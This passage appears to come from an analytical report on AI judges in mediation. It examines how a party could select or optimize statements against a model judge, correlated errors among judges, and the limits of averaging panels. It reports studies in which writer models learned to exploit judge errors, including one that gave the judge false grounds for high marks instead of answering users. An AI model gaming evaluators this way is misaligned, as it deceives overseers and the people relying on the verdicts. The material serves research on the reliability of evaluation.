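*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, had three language models rate the stance taken in 200 open-text answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, slightly above the 0.77 among three human annotators. Identifying which side a text takes is easier than judging how well it argues, and the texts covered many topics. The models may not agree as closely when judging sixteen statements for the same contractor, which all take the same side.

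A closer match is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which examines AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three language-model judges ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order on every criterion, although their absolute scores differed. Their agreement was 0.41 on a coefficient where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, far higher than the agreement among human annotators. The researchers concluded that the judges were following a pattern common to models but not shared by human readers. That is plausible, but the humans' scores were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time on a five-point scale. This kind of coefficient can be low when nearly all the scores are close together, so the humans may have disagreed less than it appears.

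Suttle and Lillis provide weak evidence that judge models share tastes in legal advocacy. The models consistently ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o as the least persuasive of the four AI advocates, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments put it last. The models may have been responding to a feature of its writing that matters little to lawyers. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their verdicts are an unreliable measure of merit.

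The same experiments show that a verdict can depend on something as trivial as which side comes first. Suttle and Lillis reran the cases that had pitted GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The six large commercial set-ups changed their decision in 11% to 18% of trials, and the least reliable small one in 58%. If a contractor tests drafts with its own argument first and the mediator's system puts the client's first, some of the gain from testing could disappear even though both use the same model.

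### Agreement on wrong answers

None of these agreement rates separates agreement due to a draft's merit from agreement due to shared error. Researchers can isolate shared error by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard from the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for guessing.

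Some of these "errors" may be due to faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. Some of the questions on which the models gave nearly unanimous answers turned out to be faulty.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is much closer to what a mediator's judge does. They rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

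That correlation probably overestimates how much error the models share. If the human rater marks one résumé too low, every model appears to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Also, the résumés came from different people, whereas the contractor is choosing between versions of one document. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that judges from different companies err independently when they score prose.

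The same study estimated which features of two models went with more shared errors. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement on wrong answers, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. On the Stanford questions, a shared company added only 2.2 points. For résumés, a shared company raised the correlation by 0.02, which could be due to chance.

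Accuracy often mattered more. On the Stanford questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. A mediator who buys a strong judge from a different supplier may therefore gain less independence than expected.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from the probability that two models give the same answer and subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

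similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so the measure corrects for chance agreement. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to one another, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

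Better models can make more similar errors and still share less error in total, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak judges each have an error variance of 1.0, half of it shared, and two strong judges each have an error variance of 0.4, four-fifths of it shared. The shared error variance is 0.5 for the weak pair and 0.32 for the strong pair. The mediator is better off with the strong pair, although the second strong judge adds less protection than one might expect, because most of its error is shared with the first.

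Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark written answers to hard problems as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the problems.

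The contractor could try to exploit this by writing its drafts with a model similar to the mediator's judge. If all 16 drafts came from that model, each would probably get about the same bonus, which could raise the contractor's score above the client's but wouldn't help the contractor choose between drafts. If the drafts came from several models, the bonus would also affect the choice. These are extrapolations from an experiment in which a judge could favor a similar model simply by making the same factual mistake, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for style.

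### Where the agreement comes from

Two judges can agree on a good draft without a common history, but shared errors need an explanation. The best-supported explanation is a common base model. Eisenstein and colleagues compared judges with and without a common base, and the transfer ratio for summaries was 89% with one and 76% without. Since the bases differed only in their random seed, the 13-point difference can be attributed to sharing a base.

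Shared web data is a broader explanation. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models could pick up the same misconceptions and the same ideas about good writing. The 25-judge experiment can't test this, because all five base models were trained on the same collection of pages. The main evidence is indirect, since it comes from models from different companies making so many of the same mistakes.

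Judges trained on the same preference data can also learn the same bias. In the data for Reddit summaries, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a writing model to score well on reward models built from this data, its summaries roughly doubled in length. They also warn that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can exaggerate the improvement. A general-purpose model not trained on those preferences detected more of the damage.

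But the preference data doesn't explain everything the reward models had in common. About 8% of the assistant replies in the data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected replies. Yet training against three of the five reward models raised the share of lists to around half. The researchers' explanation is that reward models can err in the same direction once texts move far from the training data. The contractor's selection from 16 drafts would move the text much less than this training did.

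Judges trained on the same data can also disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built from the same small Google model and trained on the same preferences. Their scores for a single answer had an average variance above 4. Some of that variance may come from constant offsets between models, which don't affect rankings, but different random seeds alone can clearly give each model errors that the others don't share.

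Models may also become alike because developers train them on each other's outputs, but this explanation has the weakest evidence. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, a stage at which developers often use text written by other models. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection. Training on other models' outputs could explain either result, but so could shared human-written data or an undisclosed shared base model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training records that developers rarely publish.

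Judges may share some errors even without common training. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and capable models may choose the same plausible one. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this, since Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. But citing a building standard by number makes a claim about a floor look better supported than it is, which could mislead two unrelated judges or a hurried human mediator.

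## Whether harder optimization carries over to other judges and to people

The 25-judge experiment got its high transfer ratios by choosing among finished texts. A contractor willing to do more work could rewrite the highest-scoring draft and score the rewrites, adjust the writing model's instructions until the scores rose, or train the writing model on the judge's scores. Any of these could raise the score from the party's judge well above the 7.5 that selection reached. Harder optimization can also change how much of the gain comes from merit, shared error or private error.

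### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-n can only find text that the writing model was already fairly likely to write. Wahi points out that this is a practical limit. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, so a large enough batch would in theory contain almost any text. But a contractor who writes 64 drafts will almost certainly not see a text that turns up once in a million.

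Repeated revision can produce a draft with several habits the judge overrates much sooner than independent sampling can. Suppose the party's judge overrates three habits of style, and each appears independently in one draft in 100. About one draft in a million has all three. If the contractor instead writes 16 drafts, keeps the best, asks for 16 variations on it, and repeats, each variation keeps the habits already present and has a one-in-100 chance of adding each missing one. If the judge's bonus for a new habit is large enough for that variation to win its round, the contractor will have all three after about 13 rounds, or roughly 200 drafts.

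Training makes the change permanent. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores them, and an update makes the above-average ones more likely. After enough updates, text that the model would practically never have written can become its normal output in every later dispute.

Changing the instructions takes fewer resources and can also have a large effect. Wahi describes a production system in which one such change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new explanations used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved.

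At least under the normal model, selection also keeps the parts of the gain in proportion, whereas revision and training can push one part far beyond anything in the original pool. A judge's error may have no upper limit, but the merit of the contractor's statement does, because the file holds a fixed set of emails, photographs and change orders. Once 800 words set them out as clearly as possible, there is no more merit to add.

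Suppose revision quickly adds 2 units of merit and then no more, while every round adds 0.5 units of error to the score from the party's judge. After 4 rounds, that score has risen by 4 units, half of which is merit. After 20 rounds, it has risen by 12 units, one sixth of which is merit. If only the party's judge makes this error, the transfer ratio drops from 50% to 17%. If the mediator's judge makes the same error, the whole gain transfers in both cases, and after 20 rounds the mediator is rewarding mostly error. The extra gain from harder optimization can therefore transfer either worse or better than the gain from selection.

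### Writers trained against small judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, produced both outcomes in one set of experiments. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human raters. This reference judge, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights called gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

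The small judges were of two main kinds. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a mark straight away. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first, and they learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its marks. The researchers trained three small writing models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had both the small judge and the reference judge mark the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

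Most writing models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from the reference judge peaked and then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original writing model did not prevent it either. In these cases, the late gains came from errors in the training judge that the reference judge did not share.

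Writers trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also approached the top mark, but their marks from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers checked about 100 answers from one of these writers, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently gave the judge false grounds for a high mark instead of doing what users had asked. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to guard against this, without success.

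The same writer also did well with a judge that wasn't used in its training. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The Llama writer scored 89.6% on creative writing, which means roughly that GPT-4.1 preferred its text to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash nine times out of ten. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%.

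Transfer was less complete on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the Llama writer scored 39.1%. Another Llama writer, trained against a larger judge that also compared pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. Training with the same format the second judge uses may help, although the size of the training judge changed too. The writers built on Qwen models didn't reach these scores on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different starting models, which is plausible because a writer has to produce a trick during training before training can reinforce it.

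The writers might transfer well when the small judge agrees closely with the reference judge. The next table gives that agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Writers' marks from reference judge late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the reference judge's scoring guides | 0.90 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Fell |
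| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers doesn't predict the outcome of training against it. Two judges had the same agreement, 0.86, but training against them had opposite results. The judge with the highest agreement used a scoring guide that the reference judge had written for each request, and writers still learned to exploit errors specific to it.

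Reasoning alone was not enough either. The judge in the third row wrote out its reasoning, but its training rewarded it only for reaching the right mark. The judges in the last two rows had also learned from the reference judge's reasoning. The amount of reasoning mattered too. With an 8B judge trained on about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer instead of nearly 1,000, the writers' marks from the reference judge fell further. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

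Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the reference judge's reasoning, and not just its verdicts, can be critical. But a small judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also learn to be fooled in the same ways. This would explain why the text that transferred so well was useless to the person who had asked for it, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation. The result with GPT-4.1 suggests that the weakness wasn't limited to one model, but OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge, so judges from other developers might not share it.

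A contractor is unlikely to do this much training over one invoice, since the longest runs against reasoning judges took about 120 hours on 64 high-end processors. A firm that handles hundreds of similar claims could reuse the writer and spread the cost. But this training produced text that attacked the judge, so a ban on planted instructions would cover it. A human mediator who read the statement would also notice immediately that it contained no argument.

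The more relevant lesson for mediation is that a party who sees the reasoning of the mediator's judge may be able to build a much better substitute for it than one who sees only its scores. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator returns an analysis of each issue, but no party will collect 164,000 of these analyses.

### Edited answers before other judges

Editing a draft's style is more realistic for most parties. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that answers edited to suit one of five judges mostly did no better with the other four. Transfer was also asymmetric, with answers tuned to some judges carrying over better than answers tuned to others. All five judges favored longer answers.

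This seems to contradict the ratio of about three-quarters found for plain selection between reward models with different pretraining. Part of the explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the edited answers that gained on the first judge also got a strictly higher score from the second, while Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the size of the gain.

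Suppose the party's judge raises its score for each of ten edited statements by one point, while the mediator's judge raises its score for four of them by two points and leaves the other six unchanged. The success rate is 40%, but the transfer ratio is 80%. If instead the party's judge raises every score by four points and the mediator's judge raises every score by one, the success rate is 100% and the transfer ratio is 25%. A low success rate is more likely when judges use few distinct scores, because every tie counts as a failure.

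Measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The judges in the 25-judge experiment were near-copies of each other, whereas these five came from different developers. The edits were also meant to change style but not meaning, so there was less difference in merit to carry over than between drafts that present the evidence differently. And each round of editing followed a single judge's scores, so errors specific to that judge could build up, as they did in Hu and Tang's experiments with repeated rounds.

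A party could try to avoid this by optimizing against several readers. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, showed that reinforcement learning can make even small models much more persuasive in simulated exchanges. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares persuaders trained this way on simulated readers who all weighed evidence strictly by the rules of probability with persuaders trained on a mixture of readers who weighed it differently. Those trained on the mixture shifted beliefs more on cases held out of the training.

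Case studies in the same work suggest that this group had learned to emphasize causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully. A mediator would count much of that as merit. The evidence is small and concerns simulated readers, but it suggests one way a party could keep more of its gain when the judge changes.

### Selected arguments before a second judge

Khan and colleagues come closest to the contractor's situation, since one model selected their debaters' arguments and other models then read them. They ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as the selecting model, and had three models judge the debates. These are some of the final rankings, with 1 as the most persuasive:

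| Debater | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no selection | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, revised after critique | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

With best-of-16 selection, GPT-4-Turbo moved from the middle of the ranking to first or second place under all three judges. Much of the gain therefore carried over to models that had no part in the selection, but some of it may not have. When Claude 2.1 debated with best-of-16, it ranked fourth when judged by the model that had selected its arguments, but seventh and eighth when judged by the other two. Each debater played only four matches, and ranks don't show how large the gains were, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated from these figures.

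The tournament also allows a rough comparison between selection and editing. For the revised version, another model wrote 16 critiques of an argument, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised the argument once. Revision helped less than selection, but its gain held up at least as well with the second judges as selection's did, as one would expect if a single revision mostly fixes real faults. A single revision is very different from hundreds of updates that follow one judge's scores.

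Selection made all three judges more accurate in debates because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the debater with the wrong one. With a single adviser, selection helped more when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that language models already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, which leaves selection more room to improve arguments for false answers.

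GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate as a judge when the arguments were selected by GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to act as an assistant, than when GPT-4-Turbo selected them itself. The researchers attributed this to the two models' different preferences. However, GPT-4-Base also strongly favored whichever answer was in a particular position, so it may just have been worse at selecting arguments.

In these debates, debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified or not. Judges were less accurate without quotations, because a debater on the wrong side could invent things more easily. The change orders and emails could provide a similar safeguard in the contractor's dispute, if the mediator's judge receives the originals and checks the statement against them.

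### When the second reader is a person

A human mediator may also read the statement, so it matters whether a gain with a model judge carries over to people. Khan and colleagues showed their debates to people who had not read the stories. These participants answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% without any help. Every AI speaker in these tests used best-of-16 selection, so the figures don't show how much the selection contributed.

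A smaller test compared model judges' ratings of the debaters with people's responses to them. The model judges gave GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 an Elo rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 a rating of 79, and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 a rating of −60. People also found GPT-4-Turbo the most persuasive as a single adviser, but they responded to the other two in much the same way, even though the ratings implied that Claude would beat GPT-3.5 about 69% of the time. This is only indirect evidence, because the debaters differed in far more than selection, but it suggests that a gain on model judges can shrink or disappear with human readers.

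Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of selection on people directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. They then had chatbots discuss political issues with adults in the United Kingdom. For some participants, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. Others talked to the same chatbots without this selection. All participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

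With two of Meta's open Llama models, selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points. For the smaller model, the shift grew from about 6 points to about 9. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the average increase was only 0.63 points. One of the two studies of these models found an increase of 0.80 points and the other found none. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so selecting among them with a reward model makes less difference. The contractor may have the same problem with 16 drafts from one good model.

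Selection was also limited because the reward model only compared replies that the chatbot had written under the same instructions. Telling a chatbot to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinion 2.29 points more than telling it to be persuasive, which is about as much as selection added for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect selection to work better among replies written under different instructions, and a contractor could easily do that.

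The main results give the gain in people's opinions but not the gain in the reward model's predictions, so they don't yield a transfer ratio. They probably make the contractor's prospects look better than they are. This reward model had learned from people's actual reactions, whereas the contractor's judge is an ordinary language model. The participants were also having a conversation, and in the same research a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message it wrote. A mediator reading a written statement is more like someone reading the message.

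The gain in persuasion came with a small loss of accuracy. For the Llama models, selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't clearly improve persuasion. Selection therefore persuaded readers more than training did here, although imitation is a much gentler kind of training than the reinforcement learning in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

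The false claims don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. They think it more likely that persuasive replies contain more claims, and that some of the extra ones are wrong. The 16 drafts in the dispute were assumed to contain no falsehoods. A real contractor who selected for persuasiveness would tend to choose a draft with more claims, and somebody would have to check them against the file.

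*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested how much of AI's persuasive power depends on the volume of text, though it didn't use a reward model to select replies. Chatbots competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and shifted opinion by 4.6 points more. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and made one group of chatbots write replies of about 51 words at human speed. Those chatbots did no better than the coached debaters, while chatbots without the limits still led by 4.1 points.

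The limits applied to both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A written statement gives neither side an advantage in speed. The 800-word cap removes most of the advantage in length, but it doesn't limit how many claims a party can make within it. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led chatbots to make more checkable claims also tended to make them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

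## Why averaging judges removes some errors and not others

A mediator who worries that the contractor's draft won because of one judge's mistake can have five models score each statement and average the scores. If one model scores statements with numbered headings too high and another scores them too low, the two errors tend to cancel. But if all five give extra points for citing a building standard, the average includes those extra points in full.

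### What averaging does to the error

Suppose a panel has J equally good judges who score on a common scale. Each judge's score for a draft is the draft's merit plus an error that is partly shared with the other judges and partly the judge's own. Over the drafts the contractor might send, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by J, to get the average, divides its variance by J²:

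Var(average error) = (Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/J, which shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 1, every judge makes the same mistake and adding judges does not reduce the variance. In between, the variance falls toward ρσ², the variance of the shared error, because averaging divides only the variance of the private error by J.

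In the worked example, each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared, so ρ is 0.5. Averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 0.6 and averaging twenty reduces it to 0.525, but no panel can reduce it below the shared 0.5.

The effective number of judges expresses the same thing as a head count. It is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the panel's:

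effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which no panel can pass while the average correlation stays the same.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At that correlation, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. The models were judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between judges could be higher or lower across 16 versions of one mediation statement.

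The effective number compares a panel with its average member, so it doesn't measure how accurate the panel is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of three leading models, one each from the GPT, Claude and Grok families, and a mixed panel of eleven that included much weaker models. The smaller panel had an effective number of 1.4 independent judges and the mixed panel had 3.8, but the smaller panel's majority vote was right slightly more often (93.3% against 91.5%).

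### What a panel does to the contractor's gain

How much a panel helps depends on whether the contractor can use the panel's scores to select its draft. The worked example had 16 drafts and variances of 1 for merit and 0.5 each for shared and private error. With the same numbers, a contractor that can run the mediator's panel of five selects on an average score with variance 1.6, compared with 2 for a single judge. The winner then scores about 2.23 units above the average draft. Merit accounts for 1/1.6 of that, or 1.40, and the remaining 0.84 is overstatement.

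| What the contractor selects on | Gain on the mediator's score | of which merit | of which overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator's only judge | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The mediator's panel of five | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| The mediator's panel, if it had unlimited members | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| A different judge | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |

On the 0-to-10 scale, the four overstatements are about 0.75, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.37 points. Going from one known judge to a known panel of five removes 0.41 units of overstatement, and going from five judges to infinitely many removes only another 0.12. With a known panel, the contractor also selects a better draft, because the score it uses is more accurate.

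The last row is the same whether the mediator has one judge or fifty. When a draft is selected on an outside judge, the private errors of the mediator's judges add nothing to its score on average, so averaging those errors away doesn't reduce the contractor's expected gain. That gain comes from merit and shared error, which contribute the same amount to every panel member's score.

A larger panel still makes the verdict less noisy. Private error in a statement's score has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points with one judge and about 0.19 with five. This usually helps, but it can also make a wrong ranking more consistent. In the earlier example where the contractor wrote 64 drafts and the client 4, the client's statement could have more merit and still score about 0.2 units lower on average. A single judge's private errors would sometimes reverse that ranking by chance, and a large panel's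 would do so less often.

The expected gain changes if the new panel members share less error with the contractor's judge than the old ones did. It depends on the covariance between the error of the contractor's judge and the error of each panel member, averaged over the panel. If the mediator keeps the original judge and adds four whose errors are unrelated to those of the contractor's judge, the average covariance drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the overstatement from 0.62 to about 0.12.

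Such judges may be hard to find, and the mediator doesn't know which judge the contractor used. Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough. On one benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at about 0.4, whether or not the models came from the same company. Errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so their errors may look unrelated mainly because there are so many of them. Small models might also be worse at recognizing merit in a dispute.

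The contractor can average judges too. If it selects a draft using its own panel of five outside judges, with the same variances, its gain on the mediator's score rises from 1.87 to 2.09, of which 1.40 is merit and 0.70 is overstatement. A party that can generate 16 drafts can probably also run five judges on them.

### How fast the overstatement can grow

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on what a search through n drafts can gain from the panel's errors. Leaving aside any constant leniency, which is the same for every draft, the expected overstatement is at most

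√(2*v* log n)

where *v* is the variance of the panel's average error if that error is normal.

The chosen draft's overstatement can't be larger than the largest panel error in the batch, so it is enough to bound the largest error. Call the errors z₁ to zₙ. For any positive number λ, e^(λ·max z) is one of the terms in the sum e^(λz₁) + … + e^(λzₙ), so it is no larger than the sum. A normal error with variance *v* gives each term an expected value of e^(λ²*v*/2), and the sum an expected value of n times that. Taking logarithms (Jensen's inequality allows this step) and dividing by λ gives

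E[max z] ≤ (log n)/λ + λ*v*/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log n / *v*), and there it equals √(2*v* log n).

For 16 drafts and a known panel of five, the bound is 1.82, more than twice the 0.84 in the table. Part of the gap arises because the bound uses √(2 log n), which is 2.35 for 16 drafts, while the worked example uses the exact figure of 1.77. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the approximation becomes accurate only as n grows. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that the winner always has the largest error in the batch, when merit also helps decide which draft wins. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of drafts, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

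The bound is more useful for comparing the two sides' efforts. Because it depends on the product of *v* and log n, a contractor can offset a reduction in *v* by writing more drafts. Replacing one known judge with a known panel of five cuts *v* from 1 to 0.6, but the contractor can restore the old bound by writing about 100 drafts instead of 16. Against a known panel of unlimited size, it would need 256. An 800-word draft is cheap enough that writing either number is not much of an obstacle.

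The proof holds even if the drafts are dependent, and however the contractor chooses among them, including by using an outside judge. But the errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Measuring the variance doesn't establish this, because two error distributions can have the same variance and very different extremes. The errors must also keep the same average and spread for the drafts actually searched, a condition that revising the best draft round after round is likely to break. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to drafts written in response to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay within the same spread given everything that came before.

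They also tried to replace the assumption about tails with assumptions a user could check, that scores stay within a fixed range and that outside measures of quality exist. On school mathematics problems, with the variance estimated from 80 pairs of answers, the resulting guarantee was as wide as the scale allowed in all 855 cases they calculated. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs. No mediator has that many comparisons of statements, so in mediation the bound can indicate how the numbers change but can't guarantee them.

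### Why disagreement is a poor alarm

A mediator who trusts the panel when its members agree, and reads the statement personally when they don't, would catch errors private to individual judges but miss errors they all share. If five judges all give the contractor's draft two extra points for citing a building standard, their scores still agree, so the mediator would trust them without reading the statement.

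The formulas show the same thing. For a panel whose members are equally lenient, the expected variance of the judges' scores for one draft, measured around their average, is

expected disagreement = ((J−1)/J) × Var(private error)

while the panel's average error has variance

Var(shared error) + Var(private error)/J

Shared error does not appear in the first formula, for expected disagreement. In the second, for the variance of the average error, it is the part that adding judges does not reduce. Suppose two panels each have five judges, and each judge has a total error variance of 1. In the first panel, 0.9 of that variance is shared, so the expected disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of the average error is 0.92. In the second, only 0.1 is shared, so the expected disagreement is nine times as high, at 0.72, but the variance of the average error is less than a third as large, at 0.28.

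In practice, some disagreement doesn't even reflect errors about the draft, because judges also differ in general leniency.

Agreement between judges is hard to interpret because, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, it looks the same whether the models reasoned independently or share training. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a fast decision model made 84 confident errors, and the median of three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. Anyone using those three judges to check the decision model's errors would usually have taken the wrong answer as confirmed.

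A falling correlation between judges can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed which answer counted as correct on a growing share of test pairs. They chose pairs on which judges easily swayed by answer order had picked the originally correct answer, so the reversal made those judges wrong. With 20% of pairs reversed, the correlation between votes had dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number had risen from 3.4 to 6.0. But among pairs with a three-quarters majority, the share of correct verdicts fell from 90% with 5% reversed to 79% with 20% reversed. The test was artificial, but it shows that one average correlation is not enough, because a group within the panel can fail together while the panel as a whole looks more independent.

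### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Other statistics calculated from the scores do no better. Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot separate shared error from merit takes two lines. Choose any quantity *h* that varies from draft to draft and averages zero. Add *h* to each draft's merit and subtract it from every judge's error:

new merit = merit + *h*

new error of each judge = old error − *h*

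Each score is the sum of merit, error and a constant, so every score stays the same even though the amount of shared error has changed. The disagreements, the correlations between scores and anything else a mediator could compute from the scores also stay the same.

In the dispute, *h* could stand for the building-standard citation. If five judges scored 16 drafts, the 80 scores would be the same whether or not the citation deserved its extra points.

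Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the same for judges that compare pairs of texts in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Developers often try to correct such judges by fitting a model with a quality for each text and a bonus for some feature, such as elaborate wording. But raising the quality of every elaborate text and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. On 48 sets of real verdicts, all sizes of the bonus fitted equally well to four decimal places, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. The corrected scores came from the model's built-in assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. Where elaborate answers really were better, the correction removed real quality from their scores.

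Bias toward whichever text comes first is an exception, because swapping the order of the same two texts can reveal it. Something similar can work for style. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in terse and elaborate versions, assumed that the two were equal in quality, and used the verdicts to measure the bonus for style. A mediator could likewise score a statement with and without the building-standard citation to see how much the citation adds. But somebody still has to decide that the citation deserves no credit, since some changes in presentation do deserve it. Moving each change order next to the delay it caused, for example, changes only the presentation but makes the statement better.

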